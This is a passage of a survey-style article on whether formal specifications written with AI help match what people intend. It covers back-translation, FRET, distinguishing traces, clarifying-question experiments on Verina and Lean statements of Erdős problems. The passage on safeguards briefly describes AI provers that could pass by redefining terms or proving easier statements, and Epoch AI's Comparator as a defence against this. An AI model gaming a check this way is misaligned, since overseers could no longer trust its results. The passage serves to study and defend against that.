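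Measurements show that model-written back-translation can be very accurate, but the method doesn't guarantee it. The language model can still make a mistake when writing the sentence, and the user can't detect it without reading the formula. Ye and Yin acknowledge that a user's acceptance doesn't prove that the formula matches the intended requirement.

The order of the steps matters too. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses back-translation earlier, to find out what to ask the user. The system samples several formulas for an ambiguous requirement, translates them back into natural language, and asks the user about differences between the resulting sentences. It then uses the answers to rewrite the requirement, which it translates into the final formula. Generating this formula after the user's last answer is risky, as the system's worked example shows.

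In that example, a signal x2 must decrease for 30 seconds if another signal, x1, exceeds 0.2 at some time between 10 and 150 seconds. The system asks by how much x2 should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user answers that they start when x1 first exceeds 0.2. The clarified sentence includes both answers, but the final formula is

F[10,150](x1 > 0.2) → G[0,30](x2 < 0.5)

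Here the 30 seconds start at time zero, so if x1 first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, the formula restricts x2 during a period that ended 70 seconds earlier. The formula also replaces a decrease of 0.5 with a value below 0.5, so a signal that stays at 0.4 passes without decreasing. The questions were good and the answers were clear, but the formula represents neither answer correctly. Translating the formula back and showing it to the user would probably have revealed both errors, which is a good reason to put this check last, as Ye and Yin do.

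In a study by Fang and colleagues, ten specialists with at least three years' experience of signal temporal logic answered the system's questions, with three specialists assigned to each faulty requirement. When two specialists clarified the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched 87.2% of the time. The requirements came from existing datasets, so the specialists were interpreting sentences written by other people. The mismatches suggest that even experts sometimes read different intents into the same requirement.

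Even a faithful translation of a formula back into English can mislead, because English is ambiguous. For example, ¬auto U request naturally translates to "the autopilot stays off until the driver asks for it." Most developers would approve that sentence without realizing that the formula requires the driver to ask eventually. The version without that requirement would probably get the same translation, so a developer could approve either formula without knowing which one they had.

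### Restricted English in NASA's FRET

NASA's FRET, which predates these systems, avoids much of this trouble by limiting the English people can use. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, 2020) describes a language in which each requirement has up to six fields. One requirement for an aircraft reads "in roll hold mode RollAutopilot shall always satisfy autopilot engaged & no other lateral mode".

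- The scope is roll hold mode, the period in which the requirement applies.
- The condition, an event that triggers the requirement, is absent here.
- The component is RollAutopilot.
- The word "shall" is fixed.
- The timing is "always".
- The response is that the autopilot is engaged and no other lateral mode is active.

A 2022 tutorial from NASA presents the fields as questions, such as what the system should achieve, during what portion of its operation, and what triggers it. A model might ask much the same questions, but here they are the same for every requirement, and no model decides which ones to ask.

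Each combination of fields has its own formula, explanation and diagram, which FRET stores as templates and fills in with the user's terms. Its developers also built a program that generates sample runs of a system, works out from the language's definition whether each run should pass, and checks that the formula gives the same result. Because no model composes the explanation, the claim that back-translation is precise by construction is close to true here. However, users have to learn the language. Developers on a NASA mission needed help at first with the finer meanings of the fields, but soon became effective because their requirements fell into recurring patterns.

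Fixed questions can still produce unintended answers, because a blank field counts as an answer. A blank timing field means "eventually". If a developer writes that upon braking the car shall satisfy "autopilot off" but leaves out the timing, a car that switches the autopilot off an hour later would comply.

FRET's scope field, which sets how long a requirement applies, raises the same problem as the brake example. NASA's tutorial starts with a requirement that an autopilot maintain altitude whenever the pilot has selected altitude hold. Its version in restricted English is "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude", with the scope left blank. The condition marks only when the duty begins, and with the scope blank, nothing ends it. Read literally, the requirement obliges the autopilot to keep maintaining altitude after the pilot has switched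 altitude hold off. A person who hasn't thought about how long the requirement should apply can leave the field blank.

### Traces that tell two formulas apart

Another approach is to show the person behaviour instead of wording. A trace is a record of what a system does step by step, and a distinguishing trace is one that one formula allows and another forbids. For two formulas φ1 and φ2, a program searches for a trace that satisfies

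(φ1 ∧ ¬φ2) ∨ (¬φ1 ∧ φ2)

If a trace satisfies one formula but not the other, the person only has to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable. If no such trace exists, the formulas mean the same thing and there is nothing to ask. For the two nl2spec formulas with different brackets, a search for such a trace would have found none and saved the user an edit.

Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, used this method to teach tasks to a simulated robot on a grid. The user types a command, such as "take one red item from 7,4", and steers the robot through one example. The program assumes that the user did nothing unnecessary, so it treats any shorter version of the example as a failure. It then looks for formulas that fit both the example and the wording. In this case it found four:

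- pick up one red item there;
- pick up one item of any colour there;
- pick up every red item there;
- cross a wet tile first, then pick up every red item there.

The program first shows the robot picking up a green triangle. The user rejects this, which removes the second formula. The program then shows the robot taking one of two red items without crossing any water. The user accepts this, which removes the last two formulas and leaves the correct one.

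Gavran and colleagues ran ten tasks five times each. The program ended with the intended formula in 38 of the 50 runs, after an average of 2.4 questions. Without questions, its first guess would have been right in only 15 runs. They report no human participants and judged success against formulas fixed in advance.

Most of the failures came from two tasks whose formulas were longer than the program's limit. Raising the limit fixed one task. The other task was to get one item from each of two places, and the program chose a formula that required visiting the first place before the second. The single example had shown only one order, and the correct formula was not among the candidates.

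The brake example shows how this can happen even if every answer is right. Suppose the candidate set contains the three readings from the first round, and the program shows this trace:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | engaged | released | released |
| Autopilot | off | off | on, without a request |

The first two readings allow this trace and the third forbids it. The developer correctly rejects the trace, which leaves only "off for good", so the program stops and returns that reading. One more trace, in which the driver asks for the autopilot and gets it, would have eliminated this reading too and shown that none of the candidates was right. But the program never shows that trace, because it has no other formula left to compare. A developer looking at the three readings side by side could at least have answered "none of these".

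ARTEMIS, built by Mendoza and colleagues, combines traces with FRET's restricted English. A language model splits a requirement into pieces and proposes several restricted-English versions of each, and the user first confirms that the pieces cover the original sentence. Each trace then covers only one piece, so it involves fewer variables. One aircraft requirement says "latch an autopilot pullup", which doesn't specify when the pullup should start or how long it should last. The model proposed nine readings, and three traces were enough to choose among them.

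ARTEMIS needs fewer traces because it tries to halve the set of candidate formulas with each answer, as in the search for a robot's speed limit. It does this by looking for a trace that about half of the candidates allow. The method of Gavran and colleagues compares the two most likely formulas, so an answer may remove only one candidate. On the same candidate sets, ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces for any requirement, while the older method needed up to 93.

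For 31 of the 218 requirements, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no reading that the experts considered plausible, even with a limit of 1,000 candidates. Mendoza and colleagues therefore added the experts' formulas to the candidate sets before counting traces. They also used an expert's formula, rather than a person, to answer the questions. The figure of 11 traces thus assumes that a suitable formula is among the candidates and that the user never makes a mistake.

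When only one formula remains, the trace to test it can't come from comparing candidates. FRET's simulator could supply one. It displays the signals on a timeline, and the user can change them and immediately see whether the requirement still holds. A developer left with the "off for good" reading could engage the brake, release it, switch the autopilot on and see the requirement fail, but only if they thought to try it.

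## Clarifying questions before a specification is written in Lean

The tools for temporal logic ask people about formulas a model has already written. A model can also ask clarifying questions before it writes anything formal. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, tested this approach in October on 189 small programming tasks, with a simulated developer answering the questions. The questions raised the score for some combinations of models and lowered it for others, but none of the changes was statistically conclusive.

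### The Verina tasks

The tasks come from Verina, a Lean benchmark that Ye, Yan and colleagues introduced in *VERINA* (2025). Each has a description in ordinary language, a correct program, a reference specification and a set of tests. One task is to remove the element at position k from a list, counting from 0. Its precondition requires k to be smaller than the length of the list. Its postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter than the original, with the same elements before position k, followed by the original's elements from position k + 1 onward.

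Verina scores a model's specification by comparing it with the reference on the tests. Suppose the model's precondition requires k to be smaller than the list's length minus 1. A test with k = 4 and a list of five elements shows that this is too strict, because removing the last element should be allowed. If the precondition instead requires k to be smaller than the length plus 1, a test with k = 5 on the same list shows that it is too loose. Postconditions are checked for whether they accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. The evaluator returns "unknown" when a condition is too complicated for it to settle.

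Verina can test a model on writing the program, writing the specification, or proving that a given program meets a given specification. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 61.4%, 51.0% and 3.6% on these tasks respectively, so a Verina score is hard to interpret without knowing the task. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026) reported that the company's agent, Aleph, scored 100% on Verina. Neither that post nor the press release that Logical Intelligence (2026) issued a week later says which task the score is for.

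The post does rank Aleph directly above Harmonic's system Aristotle, listed at 96.8%, and that figure is for proofs. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, Aristotle received the benchmark's 189 finished pairs of program and specification, proved that the program met the specification in 160 of them, and disproved it in 23. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, also calls this "the verification part" of the benchmark. Aleph's 100% is therefore almost certainly a proof score too, and it doesn't mean that Aleph can write a correct specification for all 189 tasks.

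### Results by configuration

The experiment by Allaham and colleagues is about writing specifications. Each task goes through four steps.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the description and the function's header, lists the decisions it considers open, and asks up to three or up to ten questions about them.
2. A separate instance of Sonnet 4.6 plays the developer. Its prompt contains the reference program, the reference specification and the test inputs. It must answer only the question asked, in at most three sentences, without writing Lean or copying the reference's formulas.
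3. The first model writes a clarified description in ordinary language.
4. A formalizer, which is either Sonnet 4.6 again or another model, turns the clarified description into Lean in a single attempt.

For comparison, the same formalizer also worked from the original description. A specification counted as correct only if it compiled in Lean and passed every check.

| Formalizer | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions | p-values (3, 10) |
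|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% | 0.583, 0.366 |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 0.065, 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 0.108, 0.150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% | 1.000, 0.497 |

The p-values are based on the tasks whose outcomes changed. With up to three questions, GPT-5.6 solved 24 tasks that it had failed without them, and failed 12 that it had solved. If the questions made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 6.5% of the time, which is just above the usual 5% threshold. This is also the lowest of eight p-values, and the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is to get a low p-value by chance.

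GPT-5.6 solved 124 tasks with either question limit, but with the higher limit it solved four fewer of Verina's basic tasks and four more of its advanced ones. With up to ten questions, Claude Sonnet 5 solved ten fewer advanced tasks and four more basic ones.

The table doesn't show which model is the best formalizer. Allaham and colleagues ran new dialogues for each configuration, so GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 worked from different descriptions. Each model also attempted each task only once per condition, and some results would probably have changed between right and wrong if the researchers had repeated the run.

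### How a better description led to worse Lean

When Sonnet 4.6 wrote the Lean itself, most of the losses were in the postconditions. With up to three questions, 13 fewer postconditions passed the check for looseness and 7 fewer passed the check for strictness. With up to ten, 19 and 15 fewer passed. With up to three questions, the preconditions excluded every input they should have in three more tasks, but admitted every input they should have in three fewer. With up to ten, the gain and the loss were six tasks each.

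A specification that doesn't compile fails all of these checks, which probably explains much of the drop in scores. Without questions, 162 of Sonnet 4.6's specifications compiled, compared with 147 with up to three questions and 145 with up to ten. Among those that compiled, the share that was correct rose from 70% without questions to 74% with up to three and 73% with up to ten. The clarified descriptions may have conveyed something useful, but the share could also have risen because the specifications that stopped compiling were for harder tasks.

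A clarified description usually contains more conditions than the original, and the formalizer has to express each of them in valid Lean. In one task, GPT-5.6's first specification was correct, but the version it wrote after the dialogue used helper functions and didn't compile. In another, a shorter postcondition that had passed was replaced by a longer one about the ends and the middle of a list, for which the evaluator returned "unknown".

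Several conditions can also constrain a result less than one exact condition. For one task, GPT-5.6 first wrote a correct postcondition that required the result to equal a filtered list. After the dialogue, it replaced this with separate conditions about which elements belong in the result and about the result being a sublist of the input, which together were too loose. For example, suppose a function should keep the even numbers in [2,2,3,4]. The right result is [2,2,4], but [2,4] also satisfies both kinds of condition, because it contains every even number in the list and nothing else, in the original order.

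Translating a requirement into a formal language can lose information even when the full requirement is available. Wang and colleagues compared HoarePrompt, a method that reasons about a program in ordinary language, with formal specifications that models wrote for C programs. HoarePrompt was better at predicting whether a program met its written requirement.

### One task from question to Lean

The appendix to *Eliciting Specifications* works through one task in full. The function takes two lists of characters and returns the longest prefix they share, so "cart" and "care" give "car". From the original description, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote a postcondition with three conditions: the result is a prefix of the first list, it is a prefix of the second, and no shared prefix is longer.

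Sonnet 4.6 was allowed ten questions and asked three. It first asked whether the precondition should be literally "True", be left out, or mention something about the inputs. The simulated developer replied that it was just "True", since any two lists are acceptable. Sonnet 4.6 then asked whether to express "longest" by saying that every shared beginning is a beginning of the result, or that no shared beginning is longer than the result. The developer said the version about length was fine. Finally, Sonnet 4.6 asked how many conditions the postcondition should have and what they were.

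The developer listed all five. If k is the length of the result, they are as follows.

- k is at most the length of the first list.
- The result equals the first k characters of the first list.
- k is at most the length of the second list.
- The result equals the first k characters of the second list.
- Either k is the full length of one of the lists, or the next characters in the two lists differ.

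The original description had already made clear what the function should do, and none of the three questions asked about that. The last one asked the developer to state the specification that the experiment was supposed to produce. The rules allowed this because the developer stated it in words, and Allaham and colleagues say they intended such information to reach the formalizer through the answers.

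The clarified description then expanded the five conditions into several paragraphs and added claims of its own. One was that the developer had not previously considered whether to state explicitly that the result is unique, but nobody had asked about that. Another was that the two limits on length don't follow from any other single condition. They do, because a result that equals the first k characters of a list, where k is the result's own length, can't be longer than the list. Both errors were harmless here, but a real developer would have had to find them in a long, confidently worded text.

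Gemini's new Lean postcondition contained the same five conditions and passed every check. Its earlier one had failed only because the evaluator returned "unknown" on 2 of the 11 checks for looseness and 4 of the 5 for strictness. The two postconditions accept exactly the same results, because a longer shared beginning exists exactly when both lists have a next character and those characters match. But the earlier version is a statement about every possible list, while the later one only requires the evaluator to look at a single position.

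Another task shows a real repair. The function returns the average of two whole numbers as a whole number, and GPT-5.6 at first wrote

a + b − 1 ≤ 2 × result ≤ a + b + 1

For a = 1 and b = 0, this inequality accepts both 0 and 1, although the reference allows only 0. Sonnet 4.6 asked whether the postcondition should use an inequality or an exact division. The developer asked for the division, and GPT-5.6 wrote result = (a + b)/2, which rules out 1. Many people would find it easier to say whether the average of 1 and 0 should come out as 0 or 1. The simulated developer can answer either question, so there is no penalty in the experiment for asking the harder one.

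### What a failed check shows

Allaham and colleagues don't estimate how many of their gains are real repairs rather than changes of form. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) suggests that the distinction matters. It re-examined 469 specifications that had not passed Verina's tests in four other configurations. The records for 357 of them contained errors in the testing software, and the records for the other 112 did not contain enough evidence to establish that the specification was wrong.

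The reference can also be wrong. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) searched for wrong outputs that Verina's reference postconditions accepted. They reported 16 faulty references, 12 of them too loose, and Verina's builders have since addressed 15 of the 16. Two of the affected tasks are also among Allaham and colleagues' examples, one as a gain and the other as the loss involving the filtered list. If their experiment used the uncorrected versions, the simulated developer answered from a faulty specification in those two tasks.

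Other benchmarks use proofs to score specifications. *Clever* (2025) requires a model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, object that a model might then fail because its specification is wrong or just because it is weak at proving. Their method uses smaller proofs, each showing that the specification accepts one output. A specification fails if a model can prove that it accepts a wrong output, or can't prove that it accepts all the right ones.

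The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28.05% on 164 exercises. But when Yang and colleagues tested specifications that experts had written by hand, the same model completed the proofs for all the correct outputs in only 30.49% of cases. The low score for model-written specifications therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs at least as much as the quality of the specifications.

### Asking when little is unclear

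Recent benchmarks such as HiL-Bench and AmbigSWE test whether coding agents notice missing information, ask useful questions and use the answers. Because these benchmarks generally don't check whether the answers are preserved in translation to a formal language, Allaham and colleagues chose Verina. But Verina is an odd choice for measuring the benefits of clarification, because its builders had already rewritten short or ambiguous descriptions by hand so that a model could write a specification from them.

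Feng and colleagues' system, LeetProof, wrote specifications for 188 of the tasks without asking anyone, and 150 were logically equivalent to the reference. The researchers attributed only three of the differences to ambiguous wording. Other models may misread more descriptions. Still, GPT-5.6's net gain of 12 tasks probably came largely from information about the form of the reference, as in the example of the shared beginning, and less from learning what somebody wanted.

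Sonnet 4.6 asked at least one question in every task. When it could ask up to ten, it asked about seven on average and asked all ten in 21 to 25% of tasks.

Asking questions could hurt results even though the simulated developer never got tired. When Sonnet 4.6 was its own formalizer and could ask up to three questions, it solved 24 tasks that it had failed without questions, but failed 29 that it had solved without them. If it had asked only in the tasks where asking helped, it would have solved 73% instead of 57.7%. The 73% is too optimistic, because it takes the better of two attempts at each task, and a second attempt without questions would also have solved some extra tasks. But it suggests that deciding when to ask could matter more than being allowed to ask seven more questions.

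### What a simulated developer cannot show

The simulated developer in this experiment can see the finished specification, so it never hesitates and has no reason to change its answers partway through the questions. One of the published descriptions has a heading for points the developer had not considered, and reports that there were none.

It also can't be led into wanting a different function, as a person might be. When Sonnet 4.6 asked about "longest" and offered two versions, the developer said that one of them was fine, then recited a specification that used neither. This did no harm, because all three versions describe the same behaviour. But a person who hasn't decided how to handle ties, for example, might just as easily agree to one of two offered rules, and the question would then have determined what the program does.

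Studies that compare simulated users with real ones have found similar differences. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 models playing the same role. The models were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start, and showed less real uncertainty. When the service agent made a mistake, the models tended to adjust without comment, while people were more likely to object. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The people were acting out written instructions, so the gap could be wider for people pursuing their own goals.

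Results can also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing this model shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Those were shopping tasks, so the figure doesn't carry over directly, but it is larger than any change in overall scores that Allaham and colleagues measured. Their main experiments used only Sonnet 4.6 as the developer. They suggest hiding parts of the reference from the model, or adding omissions and contradictions to its answers, to see how quickly the results get worse.

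Their experiment also doesn't show whether the choice of questions mattered, because they didn't compare Sonnet 4.6's questions with a fixed list. The simulated developer will recite all five conditions on request, so a single standard question about what the postcondition requires might have done as well. The developer also never judges the clarified description or the Lean, so the scores don't measure acceptance, let alone endorsement.

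### Revising the specification without asking anyone

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriSpecGen, a system that gets much higher scores on Verina without a dialogue. It uses failed tests as feedback in place of a developer's answers. A model first splits the description into small requirements and writes tests for each one. It then writes a Lean specification and checks it against the tests. When a test fails, the system looks up the test's requirement and has the model repair the corresponding part of the specification. Once every test passes, the model writes harder tests intended to break the specification, and continues for up to 25 rounds.

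In one example, a function must return the most frequent element of a list. In [1,2], both elements occur once, so the tie-breaking rule selects 1, but the first specification also accepted 2. The system traced the failure to the requirement about ties, and the model repaired only that clause.

The full system raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 59.0% to 86.6%. The same model scored 72.2% when it only reviewed and revised its own specification, and 73.8% when it had tests but no link from each failure to a requirement. For a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the full system raised the score from 29.3% to 50.3%, but the two simpler methods lowered it to 27.0% and 20.9%, respectively.

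VeriSpecGen's 86.6% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.6's 65.6%, because VeriSpecGen had many attempts and GPT-5.6 had one. But VeriSpecGen got no information from a person or a reference specification during those attempts, so most of what a single attempt gets wrong on Verina must be recoverable from the description without a developer's answers.

The method cannot detect that a model has misunderstood the person. In the Verina experiment, a model also wrote the program that supplied the expected outputs for the tests. If the description of the most-frequent-element task had not mentioned ties, a model would have had to choose a rule for them, and the tests would then have enforced that rule even though nobody had asked for it. This happened with LeetProof, which also tests its specifications without asking anyone. In two tasks it added restrictions that the description didn't contain,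 such as a rule for breaking ties. In three others it wrote an incorrect specification, and its tests missed the mistake because the same model had written them and every example happened to satisfy the faulty condition.

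## Stating the Erdős problems in Lean

Open problems in mathematics have no reference specification like the one used to judge answers in the Verina experiment, so people have to work out the right statement. For the problems of Paul Erdős, they have done much of this in public. Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered across decades of papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them for his own use in early 2023 and put the list on a website (Quanta Magazine, 2026). *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) reports that the list had 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, 576 of them resolved. For 318 problems, somebody had recorded a solution in Lean. Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open library that states many of these problems in Lean so that people or models can try to prove them.

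### What a checked proof settles

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement. The statement is therefore a specification, and the proof corresponds to the program that has to meet it. A statement is too loose if someone can prove it without answering the question the mathematician had in mind, and too strict if it is false, because then no proof exists.

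*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turned a paper on one Erdős problem into 8,513 lines of Lean containing 111 lemmas and theorems. The researchers had supplied the target statements in a separate file. A reader who trusts the checker can skip nearly all of the code and read only the main statement and the definitions it uses.

Formalization can even fix mistakes in the argument without anyone noticing. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Harmonic's Aristotle formalized it. The mathematicians later found a gap in the draft and couldn't understand why the Lean proof was complete. They translated the Lean back into ordinary mathematics and discovered that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked. A mistake in the theorem's statement isn't repaired this way, because a misstated theorem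 is a different theorem.

### Problem 124

Take a few bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, and list the powers of each: 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, then 1, 4, 16, then 1, 7, 49. Problem 124 asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers from these lists, with each entry used at most once. The bases d₁, …, dᵣ must all be at least 3 and satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

For 3, 4 and 7, the left side is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

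The problem comes from Burr, Erdős and colleagues (1996), in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*. In their version, as Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now states it, the sums may use only powers from dᵏ upwards, for any chosen k of at least 1, so the number 1 is never available. The bases must also have no common factor. This condition is necessary because the bases 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 satisfy the inequality, but without any 1s their powers add up only to multiples of 3.

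Erdős posed the problem again in two collections from 1997 and left out the condition about common factors. Without that condition, the claim is false unless the sums may use 1s. The Lean statement that Aristotle proved allows 1s, so the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. The criterion is applied to a single list of all the powers in increasing order, keeping repeats: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. If the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of the earlier entries by more than 1, every positive whole number is a sum of entries.

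To check this, let x be the next entry. For each base d, let dᵐ be its first power not yet on the list, so dᵐ is at least x. The powers of d already on the list add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the inequality above, these sums total at least x − 1 over all the bases, so the criterion holds. Without the 1s, each base's sum is smaller by 1 and the argument fails.

Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem in November 2025 and had a Lean proof within hours. On 30 November, Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean's library, replied 40 minutes later that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm that the statement was right. He suspected an issue with Google DeepMind's formal version, though he hadn't read it carefully, and he remarked on how short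 the proof was. About two and a half hours later, Bloom answered that the Lean statement matched a question Erdős had asked in at least one source, but that it was the easier of two versions and the proof did not appear to address the harder one.

The omission was therefore Erdős's, and the formal statement reproduced it. It is unclear whether he made it by mistake. Bloom thought that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. He also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that Erdős and his three coauthors had overlooked it. In that case, Erdős may have meant the easy question seriously. Formal Conjectures now lists the two versions as separate theorems and credits Aristotle only with the easier one.

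### Problem 728

People found out which version of problem 124 the proof had settled afterwards, but for problem 728 they agreed on a version partway through, and a model then proved that version.

Erdős Problem #728 is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, if n = 10, a = 6 and b = 5, the gap is 1 and the condition holds, because 10! × 1! is 42 times 6! × 5!. But if a equals n, the two products are identical for any b, so the gap has no limit. Whoever posed the problem presumably didn't intend to allow this case. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, records how the question changed in January 2026.

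| Version | Who chose it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How large can the gap be? | Erdős and three co-authors, in the original paper | Too vague to settle |
| One possible reading | Kevin Barreto, who on 4 January announced a proof made with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle | The website's forum judged it a partial result |
| The reading that the forum identified as the real problem | Forum participants, after discussing the first proof | Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 January to extend its argument, and Aristotle produced a Lean proof on 6 January |

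The final theorem says that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, there are infinitely many triples a, b, n for which the divisibility holds, a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, and

C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n

The upper limit on a and b rules out the case where a equals n.

Barreto confirmed that nobody had given the models a mathematical idea for the second proof. People did, however, choose the question. Terence Tao, a mathematician who tracks AI work on the Erdős problems, therefore described the problem as solved "in the spirit of the problem", as the website's community had reconstructed it. He later added that one reason the models were the first to address the problem explicitly was that its original wording was poor and allowed trivial solutions.

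The forum's verdict is more convincing because of when its members reached it. They already had a finished proof and could have declared that the version it proved was what Erdős meant. Instead, they chose a harder version before anyone knew whether a model could solve it.

### Endorsement without the author

A living author can settle such questions with one message. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on a problem by the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two families of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to that version. The researchers stated in Lean the conditions it would have to satisfy, and the agent proved that it satisfied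 them. A clarifying question is meant to get the kind of answer Green gave, but here he gave it only after the agent had proved the wrong version.

To work out what Erdős meant, the community has to rely on his other papers and a sense of what would have interested him. The website describes its version of problem 1112 as a generous interpretation of a very ambiguous remark, perhaps better called "inspired by" Erdős and his co-author. Mathematicians can fully endorse such a statement, since they can see its consequences and compare it with rival readings. But they are endorsing it as a question worth asking, and nobody can check whether Erdős would have agreed.

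Sometimes the choice of reading decides whether a problem counts as solved. The first part of Problem 741 asks whether a set A of whole numbers, for which the sums of two members have positive density, can be split into two sets that each have the same property. The density of a set is the share of whole numbers it contains in the long run, but for some sets this share never settles. The numbers with an odd number of digits make up about 10/11 of the numbers up to 1,000 and about 1/11 of those up to 10,000, and the share keeps swinging between these values. These numbers have an upper density of 10/11 and a lower density of 1/11, but no exact density.

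The agent first disproved the claim for exact density, then proved it after the wording was changed to "upper density". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that the website now marks the problem solved although the lower-density reading is still open. Across the whole project, Tsoukalas and colleagues report nine solved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count these as nine statements drawn from seven problems, and consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

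### How often a correct proof answers the wrong question

The best count comes from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, who ran another Google DeepMind agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems that the website listed as open. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Mathematicians reached a verdict on 200 candidate solutions:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed;
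- 50 were correct proofs of something Erdős didn't mean;
- 13 were correct and answered the intended question.

79% of the correct proofs answered the wrong question. In most of these cases, Aletheia misinterpreted a technical term because the researchers hadn't given it the conventions explained on Bloom's site. The other mismatches came from errors in copying or in Erdős's own papers. The longest step was checking whether a solution addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it.

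Lean would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments, but it would have accepted the other 50 if somebody had stated the problems in Lean with the same misreadings. *LeanMarathon*, which cites this study, is therefore only partly right to present the small share of meaningful answers as a gap that a complete Lean proof closes.

The share of problems that are badly stated is probably far lower than 79%. Wrong statements are often easier to prove than the ones people meant, so a search across many problems finds them first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 statements are wrong, and that a model can settle half of those but only 2% of the rest. It will produce 25 proofs of wrong statements and 19 of right ones, so more than half of its proofs will be worthless even though 95% of the statements were right. Tsoukalas and colleagues saw the same effect on a small scale. They tried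 353 statements from Formal Conjectures, and two of the nine they eventually solved, from problems 125 and 741, had first needed a more precise word than "density". Nobody has tested the unsolved statements in this way, so two in 353 is a minimum for the share that were badly stated.

A model also wrote 492 Lean statements from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number sequences and conjectures about them. The agent proved 44 that people then judged correctly stated and new. That count includes only proved statements that passed review, so it doesn't give an error rate for the 492.

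### Safeguards

The simplest precaution is for a person to write the statement and leave only the proof to the machine. *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, by dwohnitmok, summarizes Tao's account of one example, Problem 367. The mathematician Wouter van Doorn proposed a disproof, Tao had Google's Gemini check a key identity, and Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize the argument. Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand so that Aristotle could not succeed by proving something easier.

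The statement also has to stay fixed while the model works. For FrontierMath Erdős, a test built on 68 conjectures, the research group Epoch AI uses a program called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to those in a trusted copy. A model therefore can't pass by redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. Comparator doesn't detect errors in the trusted copy.

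Epoch AI relied on Bloom to choose and review the Lean statements. Formal Conjectures supplied 50 of the 68, and when it had several versions of a problem, he picked the one that best represented the problem. A model wrote the other 18, and he reviewed each of them. Adamczewski and Bloom don't report how many he had to correct. When a problem was not well posed, they chose the question that best captured its "spirit", which was usually the hardest one available. This rule protects against trivial answers, but it could also replace an easy question that Erdős sincerely asked with a harder one that he didn't. It also leaves a lot to the judgment of one person, Bloom, who runs the website the problems came from.

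Tsoukalas and colleagues did their expert review after the proofs came in, so they had to check only nine statements instead of 353. But reviewers who already know what the machine has proved may be tempted to interpret the problem to fit. Bloom reviewed the statements before the proofs came in. This matters more as proofs arrive in bulk, because a forum that can spend a morning on one surprising proof can't do the same for hundreds. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

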